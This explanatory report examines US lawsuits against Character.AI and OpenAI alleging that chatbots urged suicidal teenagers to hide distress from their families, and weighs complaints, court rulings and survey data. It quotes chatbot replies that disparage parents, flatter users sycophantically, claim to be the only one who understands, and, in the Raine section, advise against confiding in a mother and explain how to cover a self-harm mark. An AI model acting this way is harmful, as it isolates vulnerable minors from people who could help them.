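# Chatbots accused of urging minors to hide distress from their families

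## What are the chatbots accused of, and what can a lawsuit show?

Since 2024 several American families have sued the makers of AI chatbots over harm to their teenage children. They allege, among other things, that the chatbots discouraged the teenagers from telling their parents about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or helped them hide the signs. The first of the three main suits is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother filed in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Texas families sued the same company in December 2024. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide filed the third, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in August 2025. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes that suit. Anyone in crisis in the United States can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

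### Two kinds of product

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant. People use it for homework, code, recipes and many other things, and its default manner is the same for all of them. Character Technologies' Character.AI is a companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Character.AI users choose from characters that the company supplies and ones that other users have written, many of which imitate celebrities or figures from fiction.

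The difference affects who is to blame. If a Character.AI character disparages a user's mother, the remark may come from the role that a stranger wrote, from the company's model, or from a story that the user has been steering for weeks. ChatGPT normally has no role written by a stranger. The two products can still lead to similar conversations, since a general assistant will also discuss loneliness with anyone who brings it up.

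Both run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. Developers add to that model in ways that affect how it replies to an unhappy teenager. One addition is training on human approval, in which people choose between pairs of replies and developers adjust the model to produce more of the sort people prefer. People tend to like agreement and warmth, so the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter the user. If a boy types that his parents would never understand, the chatbot may agree, whereas a school counsellor would probably question that belief.

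A chatbot's memory feature saves notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text that the model processes before it replies, so an answer in March can refer to a quarrel the user had with their father in January. This can make the user feel that they are talking to someone who has been there all along. The company's system may also hold facts that should change the reply, such as the user's age.

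A persona is a written description of a character that the software places before the conversation so that the model replies in that character's voice. A description of a jealous boyfriend will tend to produce jealous lines, some of them about the user's family, unless the developer has trained the model to drop the role when a user seems to be in danger.

These are general tendencies, and nobody can tell from a single reply which of them produced it. Some plaintiffs also allege intent. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

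### Five kinds of conduct

Press reports often reduce the accusation to a phrase such as "isolated him from his family", which covers at least five different things a chatbot might do. The table gives an invented example of each, in which a teenager feels wretched about failing an exam.

| Conduct | What it consists of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Advising against disclosure | A reply that recommends keeping the matter from a parent or another trusted person | "I wouldn't tell your mother about the exam." |
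| Helping to conceal signs | A reply that supplies a way to stop others noticing | "If she asks, say the marks aren't out yet." |
| Disparaging the family | A reply that paints relatives as uncaring, hostile or stupid | "Your parents only care about your grades." |
| Claiming to be the only one who understands | A reply that sets the chatbot above the people in the user's life | "Nobody else sees how hard you tried. I do." |
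| Failing to urge disclosure | A reply that lets the moment pass with no suggestion of telling anyone | "That sounds rough. Shall we talk about films?" |

A single message can do several of these things at once. For instance, the Raines' lawyers allege in one paragraph that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood their son and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

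These accusations require different proof. One accurate quotation is enough to show that a chatbot advised against disclosure. Showing that it failed to urge disclosure over a period of months requires knowing everything else it wrote. A quotation may also show that a chatbot disparaged a teenager's family or claimed to be the only one who understood him, but neither statement tells him to keep quiet, so any effect on what he told his parents is an inference. A company that shows its chatbot often recommended talking to someone has answered the charge of failing to urge disclosure, but not the charge that the chatbot advised against it on another night.

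### What complaints, answers and chat logs can prove

A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers write it and choose what to quote, and no court has tested its claims when it first becomes public. But a lawyer who signs a complaint vouches that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be, and a judge can punish a lawyer who makes them up.

An early ruling that lets a lawsuit proceed does not show that its allegations are true. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let *Garcia* proceed in May 2025 on claims of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment, ABA Journal reports, but her ruling did not establish what the chatbot had written to the boy or what effect it had. In January 2026 Character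 Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle *Garcia* and other cases in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A settlement ends a case without a finding on who was right, so a trial may never establish those facts.

The defendant responds to the complaint in a formal document called the answer, admitting or denying the allegations and setting out defences. The answer is just as partisan as the complaint. It is often most useful for showing what the defendant does not dispute, because a quotation that both sides accept needs no further proof. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Raine complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, which need more context, but does not claim that the quoted passages are false.

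OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, so the public does not have them. By December 2025 the Raine family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

A complete log is the best evidence of what appeared on the screen, in what order and when, but it is much weaker evidence of anything that happened off the screen. If a teenager typed that he had tried to talk to his mother, the log proves only that he typed it. It can't establish whether he did try, what she noticed, or whether he would have told her more if the chatbot had replied differently. The families most need to know the last of these, which no document can establish directly.

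Most readers see only excerpts from the chat logs. If a complaint accurately quotes a chatbot telling a teenager to keep something from his parents, then the chatbot gave that advice at least once, and better advice elsewhere in the log doesn't change that. But the excerpt doesn't show how often this happened, what the teenager had just written, whether the two were writing fiction together, or what came next.

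Like the family, OpenAI has chosen the kind of evidence that suits its case. The company says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This count gives a sense of frequency that the family's excerpts lack, but it leaves out what ChatGPT said in its other replies.

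More may come out in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over records that the other requests. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI, partly to manage their shared discovery. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits in all. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to take years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

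### How many teenagers confide in chatbots, and how many in their parents

Individual cases are easier to judge with estimates of how many teenagers take their troubles to a chatbot and how many suicidal teenagers would tell a parent if no chatbot were involved.

The most careful figure on chatbot use among teenagers alone comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and 54% for schoolwork. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a higher figure for support, 18% of American teenagers, from a nationally representative survey by The Rithm Project, which asked about "personal and relational support".

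A team led from the research institute RAND has twice asked people aged 12 to 21 a slightly different question, whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling, for example, sad, angry or nervous. In February and March 2025, 13.1% of 1,058 respondents said they had (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). In November 2025, 19.2% of 1,009 respondents said so (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*).

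Some of this apparent rapid growth is probably real, but the wording changed a little between the surveys. The share of these users who came back at least monthly also fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so regular users were about 8.6% of everyone in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The growth seems to be among people who try it now and then.

In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of the respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about using it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These figures are easy to misread as measuring whether respondents hid their distress. A girl who told her mother that she was miserable, but never told anyone about using ChatGPT, would be counted as having told nobody. None of these surveys measured how many suicidal teenagers confide in a chatbot, or how it replies.

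Adolescents commonly hid suicidal thoughts from their parents long before chatbots. *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm* (Hammond, Gravel and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews, held from October 2014 to September 2015, with 342 Ontario adolescents aged 14 to 17 who reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of those with suicidal thoughts, 14.8% had told a parent or other relative, 52.5% had told only people outside the family, and 32.7% had told no one. In a separate study of more than 5,000 young people aged 11 to 17, half the parents of those with suicidal thoughts said they did not know about the thoughts, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk* (2019).

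The share of suicidal teenagers who never tell a parent depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (2021) covers more than 1,000 adolescents aged 13 to 17, of whom only some 35% to 43% had never told a parent, according to *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*. But all of them had a history of mental health treatment, which for a minor usually involves a parent. The true figure for all suicidal teenagers is therefore uncertain, though all these estimates suggest that a large minority, and perhaps most, don't tell a parent. A teenager's silence is therefore weak evidence by itself that a chatbot caused it.

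*Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 American adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had had suicidal thoughts, all recruited through Instagram in 2021. The reasons they rated highest for not telling others were wanting to handle it alone and fear of a bad reaction. Just under 28% had told no relative or friend, a share inflated by the exclusion of anyone who had told everybody. In Ontario, Hammond and colleagues found that suicidal teenagers in families that functioned poorly were less likely to tell relatives than to tell outsiders, and that those with harsher or more erratic parenting were more likely to look for help online. This makes it hard to compare chatbot users with other teenagers, since some may go online because talking at home was already difficult. These findings describe a pattern across many families and don't show whether any particular family in these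 suits fits it.

Whether telling an adult helps depends a good deal on how the adult responds. Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, interviewed 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 with a history of self-harm, recruited in late 2023. More than half described an adult who was dismissive, and some said they got worse afterwards. Others said the response made them feel cared for. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, studied 100 adolescents in an American crisis unit and found that 75% of those with suicidal thoughts had told someone. Teenagers who speak up may still feel unheard. The same paper cites earlier work on adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt, 62.5% of whom had tried to talk to their parents beforehand and felt that they weren't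 heard.

Some evidence still suggests that telling an adult helps. Rheinberger and colleagues cite a study in which self-harm became less severe only among young people who had told an adult, as opposed to a friend. Teenagers choose whether to tell and whom, so part of that difference may reflect other differences between those who tell an adult and those who don't. Rhonda Boyd, a psychologist and co-author of the Philadelphia study, gives a more practical reason for wanting parents to know: they usually control a child's access to health care.

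## What do the Character.AI lawsuits say about the teenagers' families?

The same law firms brought *Garcia* and the Texas suit, but their allegations about family differ. In *Garcia*, the lawyers describe a character that romanced a boy while he was withdrawing from his parents, and they link the romance to his withdrawal. In the Texas suit, they quote characters that insulted a boy's parents. When he planned to ask his parents for help, one character allegedly told him they wouldn't care.

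### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died on 28 February 2024. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. His mother, Megan Garcia, set out her case in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024). Judge Conway quoted messages from an amended version of the complaint in her May ruling, *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

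In one exchange, just after Sewell told the character that he would keep living so that they could be together again, it asked him to "stay loyal to me" and not to entertain "the romantic or sexual interests of other women". A boy who took this seriously might well have seen less of people his own age. But the message was about other women, and didn't mention his parents or anyone else he might have asked for help.

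Garcia's lawyers also allege that after Sewell spoke of suicide, the character kept returning to the subject. In one conversation it asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced a doubt, it replied that this was no reason to hold back. On the night he died, Sewell promised to "come home" to the character, and it asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it answered, "please do my sweet king". The lawyers read this as encouragement to die. The quoted lines don't mention death, and "home" could mean a reunion in the role-play, but a person who knew of the earlier conversations would have had good reason to stop and ask what he meant.

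The chatbot doesn't tell Sewell to hide his distress from his parents, or insult them, in any message quoted in the text of the complaint or the ruling. His lawyers infer the isolation from his behaviour. By May or June 2023 he was spending more time alone in his bedroom, and he left the school basketball team. When his parents took his phone, he looked for other devices, and he once used his mother's computer to open a new account. He saw a therapist five times late that year, but the therapist didn't know about the app.

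This is decent evidence that he hid his use of Character.AI. It is weaker evidence that the app made him hide how he felt, because depression also makes teenagers withdraw. The complaint lists what happened after he downloaded the app, but that doesn't separate the app's effects from those of depression. His mother's lawyers had every reason to quote any message against his parents that they found.

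The complaint does allege that the chatbot failed to urge Sewell to tell others about his distress. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never encouraged her son Sewell to talk to a human who could help, and that the platform had no way of notifying an adult. Her lawyers had reviewed his last messages, but she had not seen them because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

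### What characters told J.F. about his parents

Two Texas mothers filed *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) on 9 December 2024. One sued over sexual content that the app showed her 11-year-old daughter, B.R. The other, A.F., sued on behalf of her son J.F., who is autistic and was 17 by then.

J.F. downloaded Character.AI around April 2023, when he was 15. His parents didn't allow social media, limited his screen time and had set his phone to block apps with an age rating above 12. The app had a 12+ rating in Apple's store until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them. They found out in November 2023, when his mother searched his phone and saw a screenshot he had sent to a sibling.

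According to the Texas complaint, J.F. told a character that he planned to show his parents his self-inflicted injuries so that they could help him. The character replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care". J.F. answered, "You're right." His lawyers say the character talked him out of getting help. The reply gave him a reason to drop his plan, though it didn't tell him to keep quiet. His mother later found photographs of the injuries on his phone and asked him about them, which suggests that he had not shown her.

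The complaint traces J.F.'s self-harm to a character called Shonie, which told him that it hurt itself when it was sad. His lawyers say he had not asked about self-harm. Shonie said it was confiding in him because it loved him, and that it feared he would stop loving it if he knew. The lawyers compare this to grooming, in which an adult shares secrets with a child to win trust and make dangerous behaviour seem normal. Shonie's quoted words don't ask J.F. to keep anything from his parents, but they treat self-harm as a secret between sweethearts, when he needed an adult who could help. Another character blamed his parents for his self-harm and asked how they could live with themselves.

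Many of the insults began with ordinary family friction. When J.F.'s mother forgot to buy something he needed for drawing, a character said this would fit "their pattern of ignoring and neglect". When he wrote that his parents tended to be "overprotective to a degree", a character corrected this to "way too protective". A character named Bully Xiao called his mother a bitch. Another, posing as a psychologist, told him it was almost as if his parents had stolen his childhood. In these examples, J.F. supplied the grievance and the character exaggerated it, as a sycophantic model would tend to do.

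He also told one character that his parents didn't know about the conversation and would probably take his phone, or do nothing, if they found out. The character blamed the parents for his secrecy, replying that this was another demonstration of how "useless they are".

The remark that drew the most attention came after J.F. complained about limits on his screen time. According to Michigan Public (2024), a character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse. J.F.'s lawyers say the message presented murder as a reasonable response to the limits. Their reading goes further than the message itself, which expresses sympathy with such children but doesn't tell J.F. to do anything. It was still an alarming message to send to an angry teenager who, by his mother's account, had already attacked her when she took his phone.

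Not every character behaved this way. One asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and to call a hotline first if he felt the urge. His lawyers include this example and say it was one of the few his mother found. They also say the screenshots are a fraction of what his parents saw, and that the company has the rest.

### Which suit supports which accusation

The table sorts the messages quoted in the text of the two complaints by the five kinds of conduct.

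| Conduct | *Garcia* | Texas suit |
|---|---|---|
| Advising against disclosure | None | One exchange, in which a character said J.F.'s parents wouldn't care |
| Helping to conceal signs | None | None |
| Disparaging the family | None | Many messages, from several characters |
| Claiming to be the only one who understands | A demand for romantic loyalty, with no mention of family | Declarations of love, but no quoted claim that nobody else loved him |
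| Failing to urge disclosure | Alleged throughout | Alleged, with one character that suggested a hotline |

The lawyers in the Texas suit write that the app convinced J.F. that his family didn't love him and "that only these characters loved him". The quoted characters tell him that he is adored, and one says that his parents hate him. J.F. may have inferred from this that only the characters loved him, but none of them says so outright in the quotations.

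### The later family suits

In September 2025 the same plaintiffs' firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), announced three more suits. One concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023. The others concerned a 15-year-old New Yorker called "Nina" and a 13-year-old from Colorado called "T.S."

The Peralta complaint alleges that Juliana told a character about her suicidal plans and that the company neither directed her to help nor told her parents, according to KTVZ. Her mother told CBS News that when Juliana wrote that she wanted to die, a character called Hero gave her pep talks, saying it cared about her and would always be there. Such kind words may make a child feel that she has already told someone, though they don't turn her against her parents. This is a failure to urge her to tell others, without any message telling her to keep quiet.

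The Peraltas' lawyers also make a much broader claim, that the defendants "severed Juliana's healthy attachment pathways to family and friends by design". However, the suit describes her as feeling isolated when she started confiding in Hero, according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). If so, some of her isolation came before those conversations and may have been a reason for them.

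In the New York suit, Nina's family allege that she attempted suicide after her parents tried to cut off her access to the app. In another case, the mother of a boy called "A.W." says he has become angry and withdrawn since she took away his phone, according to The Independent. Sewell and J.F. also reacted badly when their phones were taken away. This pattern fits the families' claim that the children had become dependent on the app, but it also means that some of the conflict at home was about the app itself, regardless of what the characters had said about parents.

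### The theory that the design isolates children

The plaintiffs' lawyers blame these conversations on the product's design. They say Character.AI makes characters seem human, trains them to agree with users and favours replies that keep people chatting, so a teenager who complains about his parents feels understood and comes back to complain again. They also say the model was trained on internet forums full of outrage and reproduces it. Garcia told the Senate that characters are "constantly available and possessive", and that this alienates children from real people.

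The plaintiffs also argue that the company is responsible even for characters that users wrote. For Garcia's complaint, a tester created a character whose description said that she hated telling stories and wouldn't tell one if asked. When the tester asked for a story, she told one immediately. This shows that a written role doesn't fully control a character, though it may still have some influence. The lawyers' tests lasted only about two hours.

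The messages to J.F. fit the theory of escalating agreement quite well. His lawyers' claim that his own conversations didn't naturally lead to such replies is harder to accept, because so many of the quoted replies answer a complaint he had just made. The hotline suggestion is also evidence against a uniform push towards isolation. His lawyers attribute it to inconsistency in a product that favored creative replies over safe ones, which seems plausible.

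None of this proves that the company wanted to separate children from their parents. Garcia quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer's joking remark on a podcast that the product would "replace your mom", but that is weak evidence of a plan. Some of the families' claims didn't require proof of one, because under strict product liability a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects that courts see the harm but can't weigh all the benefits, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

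### How the company defended itself

Character Technologies' public statements were general. After the May 2025 ruling, it said it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide "a space that is engaging and safe", the Free Speech Center reported. It offered condolences to Juliana's family and said it worked with teen safety experts and invested heavily in safety, according to BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm*. Google, which the families also sued, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model, according to IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*. But in 2024 Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

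A more specific defence is that users can edit a character's replies, so a teenager may have written some of the worst lines himself. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that the word "edited" appears under some messages in Sewell's chats. They say they can't tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful, and that the company should have the records. The Texas plaintiffs state that they didn't edit their screenshots, but that doesn't rule out that J.F. changed a reply in the app before anyone captured it.

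In court the company mainly argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters write, much as it protects video games, and that users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a shop may defend its customers' right to buy. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Tech Justice Law, one of the firms that represented Garcia, says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, but her ruling was more tentative. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory.

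The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway treated it as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas its characters expressed. Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. An insult to somebody's mother looks like an expressed idea, so a family suing over it would have to tie it to a design choice, such as training a model to agree too readily. The ruling didn't bind the Texas court, which might have distinguished defects from ideas differently.

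Conway dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct targeted Sewell, and his mother, Garcia, had not been present. Garcia had agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other claims went ahead, including those for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

### The January 2026 settlements

The Texas suit was still pending when J.F.'s mother, A.F. (2025), addressed the Senate in September 2025 in *Testimony of A.F.* A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows that Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Duffy reports four other settled cases, which matches the number of remaining suits described here: the Texas suit, the two Colorado suits and Nina's. Mealey's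 (2025), in *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors*, counted six known suits in September 2025, so at least one appears not to be covered by the reported settlements.

The companies agreed "in principle" to settle, without admitting liability, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). No court in the five cases decided whether the messages in the complaints were complete and unedited, or whether J.F. would have gone to his parents if the character had encouraged him to.

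## What did ChatGPT tell Adam Raine about confiding in his family, and how does OpenAI answer?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025, and his family found the conversations when they searched his devices afterwards. Their lawyers quote many of them in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which they filed that October. The quotations show ChatGPT telling Adam outright that he was wise not to open up to his mother and helping him hide a sign of self-harm, neither of which appears in the Character.AI complaints.

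### The exchanges about his family

In late 2024, Adam told ChatGPT that he loved his family, saw them as good people, and lived mainly for them.

In an exchange for which the lawyers give no date, Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It said it had seen everything, including Adam's darkest thoughts, and was still his friend.

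On 22 March 2025, after a suicide attempt, Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts. It thanked him for trusting it and said there was something "deeply heartbreaking" about being the only one who knew. The quoted part of the reply doesn't suggest telling anyone else.

Two days later, after another attempt, he sent ChatGPT a photograph of a mark it had left and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT said that someone who knew him well might ask questions, and told him how to cover it if he didn't want attention. He later wrote that he had gone up to his mother and tried to make her see the mark, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered that he now had proof of how invisible his suffering was to "the one person who should be paying attention", and added, "You're not invisible to me."

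ChatGPT couldn't tell from Adam's message whether his mother had seen the mark, but it treated her silence as proof that she had failed him. It would have done better to say that she might have missed it and to encourage him to tell her in words.

On 27 March, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT said it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now about "this kind of pain". A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room that would reveal his plans, so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out.

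In April, Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that this didn't mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The lawyers date this exchange to five days before his death in one paragraph and to 10 April, the day before he died, in another.

| Conduct | Exchanges in the Raine complaint |
|---|---|
| Advising against disclosure | The advice about his mother on 27 March and, on one reading, the reply to his wish to be found |
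| Helping to conceal signs | The advice about the mark on 24 March |
| Disparaging the family | The remark that his mother should have been paying attention |
| Claiming to be the only one who understands | The comparison with his brother, and "You're not invisible to me" |
| Failing to urge disclosure | The reply to being the only one who knew, and the offer of a letter in April |

The disparagement is mild beside what Character.AI's characters allegedly told J.F. about his parents. The advice on disclosure is much more direct.

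### Two readings of the 27 March replies

The advice about his mother is the easier of the two replies to interpret. The words "for now" limit it, and a counsellor might also have thought a parent who had just reacted badly was the wrong person to approach again that night. But a counsellor would then have helped Adam reach another adult immediately. According to the lawyers, he had attempted suicide three times in six days and had told ChatGPT about each attempt.

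In the second reply, the lawyers quote ChatGPT asking Adam not to leave the object out. They then omit some text and resume with "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." They go on to quote an offer to think through "who might be safest" if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, followed by "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

The lawyers read this as a plea for secrecy. Their reading explains why ChatGPT put itself ahead of the relatives Adam hoped would find him, and it is consistent with the advice about his mother a few minutes earlier. It is less consistent with ChatGPT's offer to help him choose someone to talk to. The lawyers therefore overstate their case when they say ChatGPT urged him not to share his suicidal thoughts with anybody else.

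The reply could also be clumsy safety advice. Suicide prevention guidance commonly recommends putting dangerous objects out of reach, so "don't leave it out" could be the start of sensible advice. This would explain the opening words and perhaps the offer to find someone safe, but not "just us". Adam had also chosen the object as his way of asking for help, so advice to put it away needed to include another way to ask.

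The text the lawyers left out could greatly change how ChatGPT's reply should be read. If ChatGPT told Adam to get rid of the object and wake a parent, leaving that out was seriously misleading. If it gave reasons why his family shouldn't see the object, the reply was worse than it looks. The lawyers may also have cut only a few sympathetic phrases. OpenAI has the whole conversation and a strong incentive to point out any helpful sentence, but it filed the transcripts under seal, so it may have done so out of public view.

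The reading that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy fits the available wording better. Even on the more charitable reading, ChatGPT treated telling someone and telling no one as equally acceptable choices for a suicidal boy.

### The rules and features that the lawyers blame

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI's design choices produced these replies. They rely heavily on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave.

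From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for refusing requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024 the company replaced them with the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) calls a first draft. Five days later it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The draft told models to give distressed users a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the document on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death. The lawyers say this revision moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section that "just urged the model to use caution".

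The text that OpenAI (2025) published that February supports part of their account. It tells the model never to change or quit a conversation about mental health, and it covers self-harm in a section on "risky situations". But that section also says the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and should tell the user that there are people who care and can help. The lawyers quote the ban elsewhere in the complaint and dismiss it as ineffective.

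They also say the two instructions created an "unresolvable contradiction". In the February text, however, the ban on encouraging self-harm is a platform-level rule, which users and developers can't override. The instruction to stay in the conversation ranks lower, so the ban should take precedence if the two conflict.

Judging by OpenAI's sample replies, the rule against quitting was probably meant to stop the model from dismissing people. When a user says they might kill themselves, the approved reply suggests turning to a friend, family member or counsellor and gives crisis lines. In one reply marked as a violation, the assistant says it isn't comfortable with the topic and changes the subject. In another sample, a user asks how to keep an eating disorder from being obvious to others, and the approved reply discourages hiding it. By these standards, ChatGPT's advice to Adam about the mark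 broke OpenAI's rules.

Some of the lawyers' other paraphrases are loose:

- They say the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide. The passage they quote covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which needn't include a boy saying that he feels hopeless.
- When they first describe the May 2024 draft, they leave out its instruction to encourage users to seek support. They quote it in full later.
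- They say the rules stopped ChatGPT from asking whether a request was really about suicide. In the February 2025 text, the ban on asking users to clarify their intent appears in a section on illicit behaviour.

The lawyers note that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. The timing suggests that the new Model Spec may have contributed, but he was also becoming more unwell, which could also explain the increase. The Model Spec sets out what OpenAI wants from its models, so publishing a new version doesn't by itself change how an existing model behaves. The rule against quitting may help explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, but not why it advised him to avoid his mother.

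The lawyers also blame GPT-4o's memory and sycophancy. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam left it on. They say the feature recorded that he was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Such notes would make it easier for the model to produce lines about having seen all of him. As evidence of sycophancy, they quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam's death, so the admission is weak evidence about the version he used.

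Sycophancy also explains only some of the exchanges. ChatGPT advised Adam to avoid his mother after he described a bad conversation with her, so it may simply have been agreeing with him. But sycophancy does not explain why ChatGPT played down the closeness he described with his brother, or why it argued against his idea when he said he wanted someone to find and stop him.

The lawyers' theory that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations fits these two replies better, because both steer Adam back to the chatbot. However, the lawyers infer that intent largely from ChatGPT's replies, such as its frequent offers to keep talking. A model trained on huge numbers of intimate conversations, real and fictional, might write such lines even if nobody had trained it to hold a user's attention.

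### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI's main factual claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, over a period of roughly nine months according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025).

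OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyers themselves quote him saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history matters a great deal in determining what caused his death, but it doesn't excuse advice to keep his pain from his mother, and if anything it made that advice more dangerous.

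OpenAI's answer also says that in the days and weeks before he died, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to others, "including trusted persons in his life", MLex reports. OpenAI says he described them as ignoring him. If he was right, some of his isolation had causes other than ChatGPT. But OpenAI is relying on what a very distressed boy typed, and he may have misread people, as he may have done when his mother didn't mention the mark. His reports also make ChatGPT's replies more important, because he was still trying to get someone's attention.

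One of OpenAI's legal defences is that Adam broke its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blames his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, among other things, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. OpenAI also argues that he got around the safeguards by disguising his intentions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT itself suggested an innocent reason he might have for asking. Either way, this defence hardly applies to the exchanges about his family, in which Adam spoke openly about his attempts.

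The company also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people supply. The law protects a forum from many lawsuits over its members' posts, but it is much less clear whether it protects OpenAI, because ChatGPT generated the replies itself.

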